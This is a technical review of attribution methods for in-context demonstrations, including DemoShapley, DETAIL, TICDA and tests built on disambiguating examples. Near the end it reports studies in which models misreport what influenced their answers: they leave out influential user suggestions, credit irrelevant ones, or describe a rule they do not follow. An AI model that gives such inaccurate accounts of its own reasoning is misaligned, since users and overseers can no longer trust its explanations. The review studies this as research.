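Anyone with access to the model can compute the gradient of its loss on a demonstration with respect to the parameters. But that gradient describes the effect of training on the demonstration, and Jiao and colleagues found that for most kinds of text this has little to do with the effect of putting it in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis* (2024) still uses influence functions to choose demonstrations. The paper reports that this works but acknowledges that no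 theory yet explains why.

Most researchers have instead avoided the problem by either running the model on many different prompts and comparing the results, or fitting a simpler model that does have parameters and computing influence on that model.

### Comparing many prompts

Deleting one demonstration at a time measures its effect in a single prompt, and Qiu and colleagues' edited film reviews show how misleading one prompt can be. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, average over many prompts instead. They draw random sets of k demonstrations from a pool, measure the model's accuracy on a validation set with each one, and compute what they call the in-context influence:

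> influence of demonstration i = average accuracy of the prompts that include i − average accuracy of the prompts that omit i

Every prompt has the same length, so a prompt that omits i has some other demonstration in its place. The score therefore compares i with a typical replacement and not with nothing. Suppose again that a model fits least squares to its prompt, and put its prediction for the query (2, 1) in place of accuracy. With A, B and C as the pool, the influences are:

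| Demonstrations per prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

A's influence changes sign with the length of the prompt. Adding B to an empty prompt changes nothing, but B still gets −2.5 in the top row because A or C in its place would have raised the prediction. Scores computed from long prompts may therefore be a poor guide to influence in short ones. Nguyen and Wong computed their scores using as many demonstrations as the model had room for (up to 52). They found that the scores were most useful for choosing eight or more demonstrations and sometimes did worse than simpler methods for very short prompts.

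The method takes much less computation than retraining. With 50 demonstrations per prompt, 240 random prompts include each of 400 candidates 30 times on average, which is roughly the coverage they used. Testing each prompt on 200 validation questions takes 48,000 runs of the model, but none of them involves training, and the method needs no access to the model's internals.

In the most quoted result, LLaMA-13B did 16.3 percentage points better on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with demonstrations from the top-scoring fifth of the pool than with demonstrations from the bottom fifth. This is the largest of 36 such gaps, which cover nine tasks and four models. The median gap is about 2 points, and in six cases the bottom fifth did better. On average across all models and tasks, influence still ranks above random choice, text similarity and the other baselines, so the scores do contain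 information, though less than one would expect from the 16.3-point gap.

Some of the lowest-scoring demonstrations were plainly faulty. One had the wrong answer to whether "tea" means the same in "buy some tea" and "Would you like some tea?". But the best and worst demonstrations were rarely the same across the seven models, so how much a demonstration helps seems to depend heavily on the model. On the one task where Nguyen and Wong plotted the comparison, influence did not correlate with a demonstration's length, its similarity to the test data or how predictable its text was.

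In parallel work, *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (Chang and Jia, 2022) scored each demonstration by the average accuracy of the prompts that include it, without subtracting the average for prompts that omit it. If every demonstration appears equally often, both scores give the same ranking, since a higher average with a demonstration implies a lower average without it. Drawing prompts only from the top-scoring demonstrations raised average accuracy by 7.7% over drawing them from the whole pool.

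These scores describe a demonstration's value for a whole validation set. Nguyen and Wong later revised *In-context Example Selection with Influences* to explain single predictions. For each target question, they fit a datamodel with demonstrations in place of training examples. It predicts the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. On prompts that were not used to fit the datamodel, its predictions correlated at 0.92 with the actual margins of the language model Mistral-7B, so the demonstrations' effects on the margin were close to additive.

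They then used the scores to look for the smallest prompt that would change an answer, much as Yang, Jain and Wallace looked for the smallest set of training examples to remove. Starting with one demonstration per class, they added the most helpful or most harmful ones until the answer flipped. In a news classification task, fewer than eight demonstrations flipped the answer for 63% of the targets. For trivia questions, which depend on facts from training, eight demonstrations flipped up to 25% of the answers. The influential demonstrations often had no obvious connection to the question. For a question whose answer was William Shakespeare, the most influential demonstration was about the nickname of a Labour peer, "Lord Cashpoint", and a text-similarity search ranked it 700th.

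### DemoShapley

*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies the Shapley value to demonstrations. The method draws K demonstrations in a random order, starts with a prompt containing only the instructions, adds the demonstrations one by one and records each change in accuracy. A demonstration's value is the average change it produces over many such orders. For the three-case example, with the prediction again in place of accuracy, this gives the same values as Data Shapley. A variant, Beta-DemoShapley, gives more weight to contributions in short prompts, on the grounds that real prompts are short and one demonstration matters less among many.

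Each order takes K passes through the development set, plus one for the empty prompt. Xie and colleagues stop sampling orders when the averages settle. Averaging over orders only partly removes the effect of position, contrary to their claim, because the method adds each demonstration to the end of the prompt and so always measures its contribution next to the query. Nguyen and Wong found that demonstrations in a four-example prompt had more influence in later positions, so the values may overstate what a demonstration would do in the middle of a prompt.

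The published algorithm also skips any change in accuracy below a threshold instead of counting it as roughly zero. So a demonstration that raised accuracy by five points in one order and did nothing in nine others would get a value of 5, not 0.5.

DemoShapley finds demonstrations that affect accuracy. When Llama 3 8B classified comments as toxic or harmless, its accuracy was 86.7% with the highest-valued demonstrations in the prompt and 21.0% with the lowest-valued ones. Leave-one-out scores produced a smaller gap, from 80.3% to 40.7%. DemoShapley's values also transferred to new data to some extent. GPT-J got 65.2% of financial news sentences right with 16 demonstrations that DemoShapley had picked from film reviews, compared with 53.2% with random film reviews and 55.3% with no demonstrations. But on a harder version of a yes/no question set, the gain over random choice was under one point.

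Xie and colleagues also mislabelled 10 of 100 candidates and checked whether they ended up at the bottom of the ranking. For toxicity, the bottom 20 contained seven of the ten with both models they tested, compared with two expected by chance. For income prediction, it contained five or six, no better than the in-context influence scores. They think the mislabelled toxicity examples were easier to detect because calling an insult harmless contradicts what the model learned in training, while the model has no prior knowledge of a stranger's income for a wrong label to contradict.

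### Fewer runs with slopes

Sampling becomes expensive when the pool is large. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, estimate most of the outputs instead of computing them. A demonstration can't change the parameters, but it does change the numbers that enter the model, so they use the gradient with respect to those numbers. They run the model on a reference prompt S₀, compute that gradient, and estimate the output for any other prompt S:

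> output(S) ≈ output(S₀) + gradient · (embedding of S − embedding of S₀)

They estimate the loss this way for many random prompts and score each demonstration by the average estimated loss of the prompts that include it. This is Chang and Jia's score computed from estimates instead of model runs, which made selecting demonstrations up to 37.7 times faster.

Zhang and colleagues report an approximation error below 1%, but they square the relative error before averaging it. A squared error of 1% corresponds to a typical error of about 10% in the output. That may well be accurate enough for choosing demonstrations from averages over many prompts. It may not be accurate enough for explaining one prediction, because the effect of a single demonstration may be smaller than the error.

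### DETAIL

*DETAIL* (2024), by Zijian Zhou and five colleagues, instead finds parameters to which the influence function can be applied. If a language model solves a regression problem over its demonstrations, as the gradient-descent account suggests, we can write down the regression and use its weights as those parameters.

The regression's inputs are the model's own internal representations. A demonstration in a language prompt has many tokens, so the method takes a single vector mᵢ, from a middle layer at the last token before the label, where earlier research suggests that information about the demonstration collects. It then fits weights β that predict the labels yᵢ from these vectors. With 20 demonstrations and 4,096 numbers in each vector, countless weights would fit perfectly, so a ridge penalty λ|β|² keeps them small. The loss of one demonstration is

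> (mᵢ · β − yᵢ)² + λ|β|²

Its gradient, apart from a factor of 2, is

> gᵢ = (mᵢ · β − yᵢ) mᵢ + λβ

The influence function multiplies the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the demonstration's gradient, as in ordinary training. Writing K for the sum of the matrices mᵢmᵢᵀ, the score is proportional to

> g_qᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ

A high score means the demonstration helps with the query. One run of the model produces all the vectors, and randomly compressing each from 4,096 numbers to 1,000 makes the calculation about ten times faster with little loss.

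If we also use demonstration i as the query, we get its self-influence, which is high when the demonstration doesn't fit in with the others. Zhou illustrates this with a prompt that contains correct sums, such as 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 5 = 7, and the incorrect sum 4 + 2 = 8. A good score should identify the incorrect sum before the model imitates it.

In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues replaced the usual labels with letters that carry no meaning, so that the models could not fall back on what they already knew. They used 20 demonstrations per prompt, mostly with Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b. The tests were of four kinds:

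- **Removal.** Removing the demonstrations that the method scored as helpful, or corrupting their labels, hurt accuracy faster than doing the same to the low-scoring ones. In a comparison with other methods, the researchers removed half of each prompt. On sentences that were either subjective or objective, accuracy was then 74.7% with DETAIL's choices and 65.4% with random ones. On news topics, the gain was only from 37.9% to 41.2%.
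- **Mislabelled demonstrations.** With four wrong labels in each prompt, self-influence found them much sooner than leave-one-out scores, which did little better than checking the demonstrations at random.
- **Reordering.** A mislabelled demonstration did most harm in the middle of the prompt. Moving the suspicious ones towards the ends raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points. The researchers used a different arrangement for one of the three datasets, after seeing where errors did most damage in each, so part of the gain may come from tuning.
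- **Transfer.** They computed the scores on Vicuna-7b and used them to edit prompts for GPT-3.5, whose internals they could not access. Choosing which half of the demonstrations to keep raised accuracy by 17.9 points on average over random choice. Reordering helped by 2 to 3 points when three labels were wrong and by almost nothing when all were right.

Self-influence was better than leave-one-out at finding mislabelled demonstrations, but that doesn't make it a better explanation of the model's answer. Its advantage is unsurprising, because it measures how badly a demonstration's label fits the rest of the prompt. In this comparison, leave-one-out measured how much each demonstration affected the answer to one query, and a demonstration with a wrong label may barely affect that answer.

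The transfer result makes the scores more useful in practice but harder to interpret as explanations of a single model. If scores from Vicuna improve prompts for GPT-3.5, they probably measure the quality of the examples, such as whether their labels are right, at least as much as how Vicuna used them. Nguyen and Wong's seven models disagreed about which demonstrations were best, so scores specific to one model should differ between models too.

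### TICDA

Tabular foundation models are transformers that take a whole training table as their prompt, one demonstration per row, and predict the labels of new rows. The original TabPFN learned to do this from about ten million artificial datasets. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) that leave-one-out scores and Data Shapley are feasible for such a model because they require no real retraining. They also offer a score that takes less compute, the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the row's values. But TabPFN could handle only about 1,000 rows at that time, and with thousands of rows, leave-one-out requires thousands of runs, each on a very long prompt.

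TICDA (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, October 2026) needs only one run. Like DETAIL, it fits a ridge regression to the model's representations of the demonstrations. The regression is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. The representation of row i is mᵢ, and its residual rᵢ is the surrogate's predicted class scores minus the recorded label. The Hessian H is the sum of the matrices mᵢmᵢᵀ plus λI.

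Now give demonstration i a little extra weight ε. By the same steps as for any influence function, the surrogate's weights move by −ε H⁻¹mᵢrᵢᵀ, and its class scores for the query therefore move by −ε (m_qᵀH⁻¹mᵢ) rᵢ. The query's loss is half the squared length of its residual r_q, so it changes by −ε (m_qᵀH⁻¹mᵢ)(r_q · rᵢ). TICDA divides by ε and reverses the sign, so that a positive score means that the demonstration helps:

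> score of i for query q = (m_qᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ) × (r_q · rᵢ)

The left-hand factor measures how similar the two rows are, adjusted for all the other rows. The right-hand factor is positive when the surrogate errs in the same direction on both rows, in which case giving the demonstration more weight would help correct both errors.

For the three-case example, let the features serve as representations, leave out the penalty, and suppose that the query's true outcome is 4. The surrogate predicts 3, so r_q is −1:

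| Demonstration | Similarity to query | Residual | Score | True rise in the query's loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1/3 | +1/3 | +3/2 |

The surrogate predicts too low a value for both the query and C, so C helps, but too high a value for A, so A hurts. As in ordinary training, the scores are too small because each case has a leverage of 2/3. Benihaddadene and colleagues derive an exact formula for the effect of deleting a case from the surrogate, which gives the right-hand column. They expect the simple score to be close to the exact one for large tables. With 4,096 rows and representations of 512 numbers, the average leverage is below 1/8.

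The score requires the query's true label because it explains the loss, not the prediction. Someone explaining a prediction without knowing the true label would have to use the predicted label instead, as Hanawa and colleagues do for training examples.

### Holding the representations fixed

Removing a row from the prompt changes the surrogate in two ways. The regression loses one case, and the model computes slightly different representations for the query and every remaining row, because each representation depends on the whole table. Measuring the change in representations would require running the model again for each row, which TICDA is meant to avoid, so the method assumes the representations stay the same.

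To check this, Benihaddadene and colleagues deleted rows from four datasets, reran the TabICL model, and measured how far the representations moved relative to their length. The median change was 2.9% with 512 demonstrations, about 0.5% with 4,096, and 0.24% with 8,192. Deleting a mislabelled row moved the representations 1.6 to 1.8 times as far as deleting a correctly labelled one.

These changes are small, but so is the effect that the method estimates. The median change and the effect of one typical row on the regression both shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows, so the neglected part could remain a fixed fraction of the total effect however large the table is. A better check would compare the surrogate's deletion effects with and without new representations. The paper defines that comparison but reports only how far the representations move, so the main evidence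 for the assumption is how well the final scores match real deletions.

### Self-influence and query-influence

TICDA produces two scores for different purposes. Query-influence is the score above, usually averaged over a set of labelled validation rows. A negative value means that removing the demonstration should improve the predictions. Self-influence uses the demonstration as its own query, which simplifies the formula to

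> self-influence of i = leverage of i × squared length of rᵢ

This score can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a demonstration helps or harms anything else. A high score means the demonstration's recorded label differs from the label predicted from the others, and the demonstration is unusual enough to have pulled the surrogate's fit towards it.

DETAIL's self-influence differs from TICDA's because of the ridge penalty. DETAIL treats the penalty as part of each demonstration's loss. According to Benihaddadene and colleagues, its score therefore estimates the effect of deleting the demonstration and the entire penalty together, which isn't what happens when somebody deletes a line from a prompt. With λ = 1, the difference shows up even in the three-case example:

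| Demonstration | TICDA | DETAIL | True rise in its own loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 0.193 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.053 | 0.334 | 0.110 |
| C | 0.281 | 0.070 | 0.844 |

TICDA ranks the three demonstrations correctly, while DETAIL ranks C as the least suspicious, although C is by far the worst fit. Assigning each demonstration only a third of the penalty corrects DETAIL's ranking, and its formula then gives 0.011, 0.089 and 0.154.

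DETAIL doesn't make it entirely clear which version is intended. It includes a full penalty in each demonstration's loss, so the total loss over n demonstrations should contain n penalties, but the matrix in its final formula contains only one. If the fit used n penalties, deleting a demonstration would remove only that demonstration's penalty, and the objection would be much weaker.

### The comparison on 38 datasets

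Benihaddadene and colleagues tested the methods with two tabular models, TabDPT and TabICL, on 38 classification datasets with up to 4,096 demonstrations each. They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between a method's scores and the true leave-one-out effects. To test how well the methods find label errors, they corrupted 20% of the labels and calculated the AUC, the chance that a random mislabelled row ranks as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

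| Method | TabDPT, correlation | TabDPT, AUC | TabICL, correlation | TabICL, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (reference) | 0.90 | (reference) | 0.80 |
| DemoShapley | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| TICDA | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DETAIL | −0.06 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.37 |

Adding up the integrated gradients scores within each demonstration gave a correlation of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.60 on TabDPT. TICDA and DETAIL both took under three seconds, and the other methods took hundreds to thousands of times as long.

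On TabDPT, DemoShapley is clearly more faithful than TICDA, and leave-one-out is slightly better than TICDA at finding label errors. On TabICL, TICDA and DemoShapley are about equally faithful, and TICDA finds label errors best. These results support using TICDA because it comes close to the slow methods in a tiny fraction of the time.

These results are less convincing as evidence against the competing methods. The TICDA paper ran the comparison itself and gave DemoShapley only eight random orders, so DemoShapley's scores probably contain considerable sampling noise. DETAIL was designed for prompts with about 20 demonstrations and thousands of dimensions, where the regression can fit every label, but these tables have up to 4,096 demonstrations and far fewer dimensions. DETAIL also changed the penalty λ to suit the task, from 10⁻⁹ for finding wrong labels to 1 for removal, while this comparison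 used 10 throughout. An AUC of 0.37 means that reversing DETAIL's ranking would have given 0.63, so something systematic went wrong, and the treatment of the penalty is a plausible cause. The result is a good reason not to use DETAIL in this form on large tables, but it doesn't overturn the earlier results on language prompts.

TICDA's faithfulness figures also come from self-influence, but explaining a prediction for a new case requires query-influence. On TabICL, query-influence had a correlation of only 0.33 with leave-one-out.

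A method can be good at finding label errors without being faithful to the model. On TabICL, TICDA finds errors better than leave-one-out does (0.89 against 0.80), although leave-one-out is the standard for faithfulness here. A program might also find many errors without using the model at all, just by comparing each row's label with those of similar rows.

That hardly matters for cleaning up a prompt. With 40% of the labels wrong, removing up to half of the demonstrations by query-influence gave better predictions than keeping them all. The scores also carried over to other models. Using TabICL's scores to remove 20% of the demonstrations for a newer model, TabPFN-3, raised its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) from 59.0% to 65.0%, while random removal lowered it to 58.3%.

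### Does influence on a surrogate explain the model?

DETAIL and TICDA calculate influence on a regression, but the regression didn't produce the prediction. DETAIL justifies the substitution by saying that the model runs a similar regression internally. For language models, the evidence for this is weak. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, switching from prompting with demonstrations to training on them by gradient descent changed LLaMA's outputs more than reordering the demonstrations in the prompt did. Gradient descent also needed many more examples to reach the same accuracy.

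TICDA doesn't depend on that claim, because it treats the regression only as a convenient approximation, but it leaves open what the approximation misses. In TabICL, the method reads the representations before the layers that carry out in-context learning, so the regression replaces the part of the network whose use of the demonstrations we want to explain. In TabDPT, it reads them halfway through.

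A surrogate that uses the model's own representations may still behave differently from the model. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares a later version of TabPFN with nearest-neighbour rules, which predict a row's label from the labels of the closest rows. Rules that measured distance between raw inputs agreed with TabPFN on 78% to 81% of predictions, but rules that used plain distances between TabPFN's internal representations agreed on only 54% to 56%. The best rule with a fitted distance measure agreed on about 84%. A ridge regression is more flexible than a nearest-neighbour rule and may do better, but anyone using a surrogate to explain a prediction should at least check that the surrogate makes the same prediction.

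Agreement on predictions isn't enough to validate the scores either, because two models can give the same answer for a query and respond differently when a demonstration is removed. The test is whether the scores match the effects of deleting demonstrations, measured on the model itself. TICDA's correlations of 0.79 and 0.67 are direct evidence of that match, however the method arrives at its scores. They show that the ranking is roughly right, but not that any individual score has the right size or even the right sign. A sensible way to use such a method would be to pick out a few important demonstrations with it and then delete those from the real prompt, which takes only a few runs.

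Another solution is to build the simple calculation into the model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the final prediction layer of a tabular model with a kernel, a function that turns the similarity between two rows into a weight. Every prediction is then a weighted average of the labels in the prompt, and the user can read off the weights. No surrogate is needed, because the weighted average is the model's actual last step. On 55 datasets, the modified models performed about as well as existing ones. But the weights show how much each row contributes, which can differ from the effect of deleting it. Case A, for example, contributes +1 to a least-squares prediction that would rise without it. Deleting a row would also change the representations from which the model calculates all the other weights,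 so measuring the effect of a deletion still takes another run.

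## Can input attribution find the demonstration that settled the rule?

Researchers can check a method for scoring demonstrations by deleting demonstrations and comparing the effects with the scores. Ye and colleagues instead built prompts in which one demonstration settles what the rule is, and checked whether standard input attribution methods gave that demonstration the highest score.

### Prompts with one decisive demonstration

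In an ordinary prompt, nobody knows which demonstration mattered most. If the prompt contains four film reviews labelled positive or negative, any of them may be enough to show that the task is to judge sentiment. The model may also need none of them because it learned the task in training. Asking people to pick the most important demonstration would only measure which choice seems plausible to them.

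The solution comes from psycholinguistics, where researchers give a learner examples that fit two rules and then a test case on which the rules disagree, to see which rule the learner tends to adopt. Ye and colleagues add one more example, which fits only one of the rules:

> aa → aaaa
> hh → hhhh
> vvv → vvvvv
> i →

The first two lines fit both "add two letters" and "double the number of letters". The third fits only "add two letters", so the answer is "iii". If the third line were "vvv → vvvvvv", the rule would be doubling and the answer would be "ii". The third line is the disambiguating example because it is the only one whose deletion would leave the rule open.

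The disambiguating demonstration can't always settle the rule alone. "vvv → vvvvvv" also fits "add three letters", and only a comparison with another line rules that out. Order matters for the same reason. If the disambiguating demonstration came first, a model reading from left to right could work out the rule at the second line, and that line could equally be called decisive. The first version of *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process Elicited in In-Context Learning?* (2024) didn't exclude such prompts, but the published version does.

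There are five tasks of this kind:

| Task | Rule A | Rule B | Disambiguating example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | Output the letter in a fixed position, such as the third | Output the letter that differs from the rest | "kikk" gives k under A, i under B |
| Add-or-Multiply | Add a fixed number of letters | Multiply the number of letters | "vvv" gives five letters under A, six under B |
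| Verb-Object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city | "like" with an animal |
| Tense-Article | True if the verb ends in "-ing" | True if the first word is "The" | "A", with an "-ing" verb |
| Pos-Title | True if there is an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case | An adjective, without title case |

The sixth task, associative recall, has no rule to infer, so the decisive demonstration is simply the one that contains the answer.

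Each task has 360 questions, with 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations in the prompt, and in the first five tasks each rule is correct half the time. The models were Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) and Mistral-7B. The test makes sense only if a model uses the disambiguating example, so Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task, using different tokens from those in the test. The fine-tuned models answered at least 94% of the questions correctly in every case but one (Gemma-2-9B got 85.5% on Linear-or-Distinct). The analysis leaves out wrong answers. The original models gave similar patterns, though with rather low attribution scores on the last three tasks in the table.

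### From token scores to a winning demonstration

The four attribution methods were erasure, gradient norm, input times gradient and integrated gradients. For the first three, Ye and colleagues used contrastive scores, which explain why the model gave the correct answer rather than the answer under the other rule. Suppose that erasing a line lowers the probability of "iii" from 1 to 0.7, with 0.2 going to "ii" and 0.1 to other outputs:

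> plain erasure score = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3
>
> contrastive erasure score = (1 − 0.7) − (0 − 0.2) = 0.5

Probability that moves to the rival answer counts twice as much as probability that moves anywhere else. This favours demonstrations that distinguish between the two rules over those that only show what an answer looks like. The gradient-norm method takes the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities, then computes the norm of that gradient.

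A demonstration's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, except with erasure, which blocks the whole demonstration at once. Summing could favour longer demonstrations when the scores are gradient norms, which are never negative. But the overall results were similar when Ye and colleagues used the highest token score in each demonstration instead, so length probably isn't the main influence on the results.

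They then counted how often the disambiguating example got the highest score (top-1 accuracy) and how often it was among the two highest (top-2 accuracy). They included top-2 accuracy because a model may need to compare the example with another demonstration. With ten demonstrations, guessing would give 10% and 20%, and with 100 it would give 1% and 2%.

### Simple methods did best

Erasure was the most accurate method overall, partly because the disambiguating example is defined as the one whose removal leaves the rule ambiguous. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the result mainly as a check that the tasks work as intended. Using erasure on a real prompt also requires someone to decide what to erase, which is harder when each demonstration isn't a single line.

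Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients did worst. Gradient norm also often beat choosing the demonstration whose text was most similar to the query and its answer. Adding up attention weights generally worked poorly. But no method was reliable across tasks and models. Verb-Object, Tense-Article and Pos-Title were difficult for all of them, and some often failed even at recall, where the prompt contains the answer next to the right key.

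Ye and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients fails because of the path it follows. For one word in a review, the path from a blank embedding to "excellent" might pass near "okay" and "good", so the gradients describe increasing praise. For a whole prompt, the halfway point consists of half-strength demonstrations that may not represent the same task, or any task. Using padding tokens instead of zeros as the baseline worsened the results for Gemma-2-2B.

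The comparison may also slightly disadvantage integrated gradients, the only one of the four methods without a contrastive version. Its scores explain why the model outputs "iii" rather than whatever it would output after a blank prompt. Every demonstration contributes to that difference by showing the format, so the disambiguating example is less likely to stand out.

Datta, Wang and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that integrated gradients reliably captures the influence of individual examples on a model's predictions, and that later examples generally get higher scores, as other kinds of method have also found. Both results could be right, since a method can track broad patterns such as the effect of position and still miss the one example that settles a rule.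 The test with a known answer is better evidence of whether a method can find that example. Integrated gradients also did poorly on the tabular models in the TICDA comparison.

The ranking of the other methods depends on implementation details. The same four researchers had tried a smaller version of the test in a Japanese conference paper, *文脈内学習における文脈内事例の寄与度推定* (roughly, "Estimating the contribution of in-context examples in in-context learning", 2024). It used three demonstrations and the original Llama-2 models. Gradient norm found the disambiguating example more than 80% of the time, while the other five methods, including erasure, were close to the 33% expected from guessing.

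Erasure should have done better, because deleting the disambiguating example lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 47%, while deleting another demonstration hardly changed it. It probably failed because this version erased one token at a time and added up the effects. In a line such as "bbebb → e", the letter e appears twice, so the model can still recover the rule after either one is erased. The contrastive gradient norm failed too. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it gave the first demonstration the highest score on every question.

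### Why erasure misses

Even in the published experiment, with whole demonstrations erased, accuracy was far from 100% on most tasks. What erasure finds depends on what the model does when both rules fit. Suppose the correct answer is "iii" and the model gives it with certainty when it has the full prompt. These are the possible scores for the line "vvv → vvvvv":

| When both rules fit, the model | Probability of "iii" without the line | Erasure score | Contrastive score |
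|---|---|---|---|
| always adds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| is undecided | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| always doubles | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The other two lines score 0 in every row because the rule is still settled without them. So erasure identifies the right line in the last two rows but no line in the first, where the model would have added two letters anyway.

To find out how common this is, Ye and colleagues removed the disambiguating example from the prompts and tested Gemma-2-2B again:

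| Task | Right without the example when rule A is correct | Right without the example when rule B is correct | Erasure, top-1 | Erasure, top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Verb-Object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Tense-Article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Pos-Title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |
| Add-or-Multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |

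In the first three tasks, the model has a default rule that it applies almost every time. In Linear-or-Distinct, for example, it goes by position. The default is correct for half the questions, and on those erasure can only guess. If erasure always succeeds on the other half, its top-1 accuracy should be

> 50% × 100% + 50% × 10% = 55%

and its top-2 accuracy should be 60%. The actual figures for these three tasks are 50% to 56% and 53% to 58%, so the explanation fits quite well. The small shortfall may come from the effect of position, which Ye and colleagues found in all the methods. If the first demonstration tends to get the highest score when nothing else distinguishes them, erasure will do worse than guessing, because the first demonstration is never the right one.

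The other two tasks are harder to explain. The model's defaults are about equally weak in both, since it follows one rule about two thirds of the time, yet erasure scores 92% on one and 51% on the other. A weaker default alone doesn't predict better results, because without the disambiguating example the model is right on about half the questions in every task. If erasure succeeded only when the answer changed, it should score about 55% on all five tasks.

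Add-or-Multiply can exceed 55% because erasure measures changes in probability, not just changes in the answer. If Gemma splits its probability between the two answers without the disambiguating example, as in the "undecided" row above, removing the example clearly changes the probability even when the answer stays right. In Pos-Title, Gemma may strongly favor one answer to each question but apply different rules to different questions, perhaps depending on the words. Removing the example would then again have no effect on half the questions. Confirming this would require the probabilities of the two answers without the example, because the reported accuracies aren't enough.

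### Is a score of zero wrong?

Ye and colleagues count these cases as failures of erasure and conclude that input attribution has an inherent difficulty with a model's default rules. But when the model would have given the same answer without the disambiguating example, that example's leave-one-out effect is zero, even though the example is logically necessary to work out the rule. A method that always gave it the highest score would get 100% on the test but misrepresent the effect of deleting it in such cases.

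The zero is also misleading because the model does use the line. Suppose we change "vvv → vvvvv" to "vvv → vvvvvv" instead of deleting it. Doubling is now correct, and the fine-tuned models answer nearly all such prompts correctly, so the answer should change from "iii" to "ii", even if the model adds by default. Deletion doesn't show this effect because the baseline, a prompt without the line, produces the same answer as the original prompt.

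I think editing is the better test of whether the model took its rule from a particular demonstration. It requires a plausible alternative label, which is easy to find here because there are only two rules. In an ordinary prompt, someone would have to choose the alternative, and the result would depend on that choice. LIME and SHAP, which Ye and colleagues didn't test, usually work by removing parts of the input, so they would probably have the same problem as erasure.

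### Larger models and longer prompts

Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models. The paper doesn't establish why, but this trend means that good results on a small model are weak evidence that a method will work on a large one. The largest model in the experiment had 27 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards.

Longer prompts were less of a problem. On Gemma-2-2B, the accuracy of the gradient methods stayed about the same or rose when the number of demonstrations increased from ten to 50 or 100, even though the chance of guessing correctly on the top-2 measure fell from 20% to 2%.

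Ye and colleagues also numbered the demonstrations, gave the model the correct answer, and asked it which single example was most helpful. This showed the opposite pattern. Larger models did better, especially on Linear-or-Distinct and recall, but accuracy fell consistently as the number of demonstrations grew. Asking may therefore be worth trying with a large model and a short prompt, but the answer needs careful interpretation, because a model given the correct answer can work out which example a sensible person would need, whether or not its own answer depended on that example. The question also assumes that one example was helpful, so the model can't reply that it would have given the same answer anyway.

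Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) allow that reply in *Did the Model Use That?*. They tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5, on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its response by naming any outside information its answer depended on, or writing "none". To check these reports, they ran each question four more times without the suggestion, and counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of the new runs.

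Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55% of the influential suggestions and credited 23% of the others. It was therefore right in 55% of the first kind of case and 77% of the second, an average of 66%. That is the highest of the eleven models, and guessing would give 50%.

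These were suggestions rather than demonstrations, so the figures may not carry over directly. But the scoring treats "none" as correct when the model would have given the suggested answer anyway. Ye and colleagues' earlier test lacks this provision, so only naming the disambiguating example counts as correct, even when that example agrees with the model's default.

Training can improve this kind of self-report. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own responses, after correcting the final line to match the removal test. For Qwen3-8B, the average success rate rose from 49% to 86%. The rate was only 75% when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, and a prompt with ten demonstrations would probably be harder still. A model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting other influences, such as the output of a tool, so models may need separate training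 to report the influence of demonstrations.

A model can also describe the right rule without following it. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (November 2026) tested models that take both images and text, using pictures with conflicting objects and examples whose answers always followed one cue, such as the object at the top. The paper reports that Gemma-4-12B usually named the top/bottom rule when asked to explain the examples, but answered new questions according to the bottom object, whichever one the examples favoured. Its good explanation of the examples would therefore have been a poor explanation of its answers.

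### Newer models and written reasoning

Demonstrations that identify the rule still help larger models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts made up of these demonstrations with prompts made up of ambiguous ones, using models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was consistently higher with the demonstrations that identify the rule, and the gap generally grew with more of them. The experiment changed whole sets of demonstrations and didn't test whether an attribution method could pick out the important ones.

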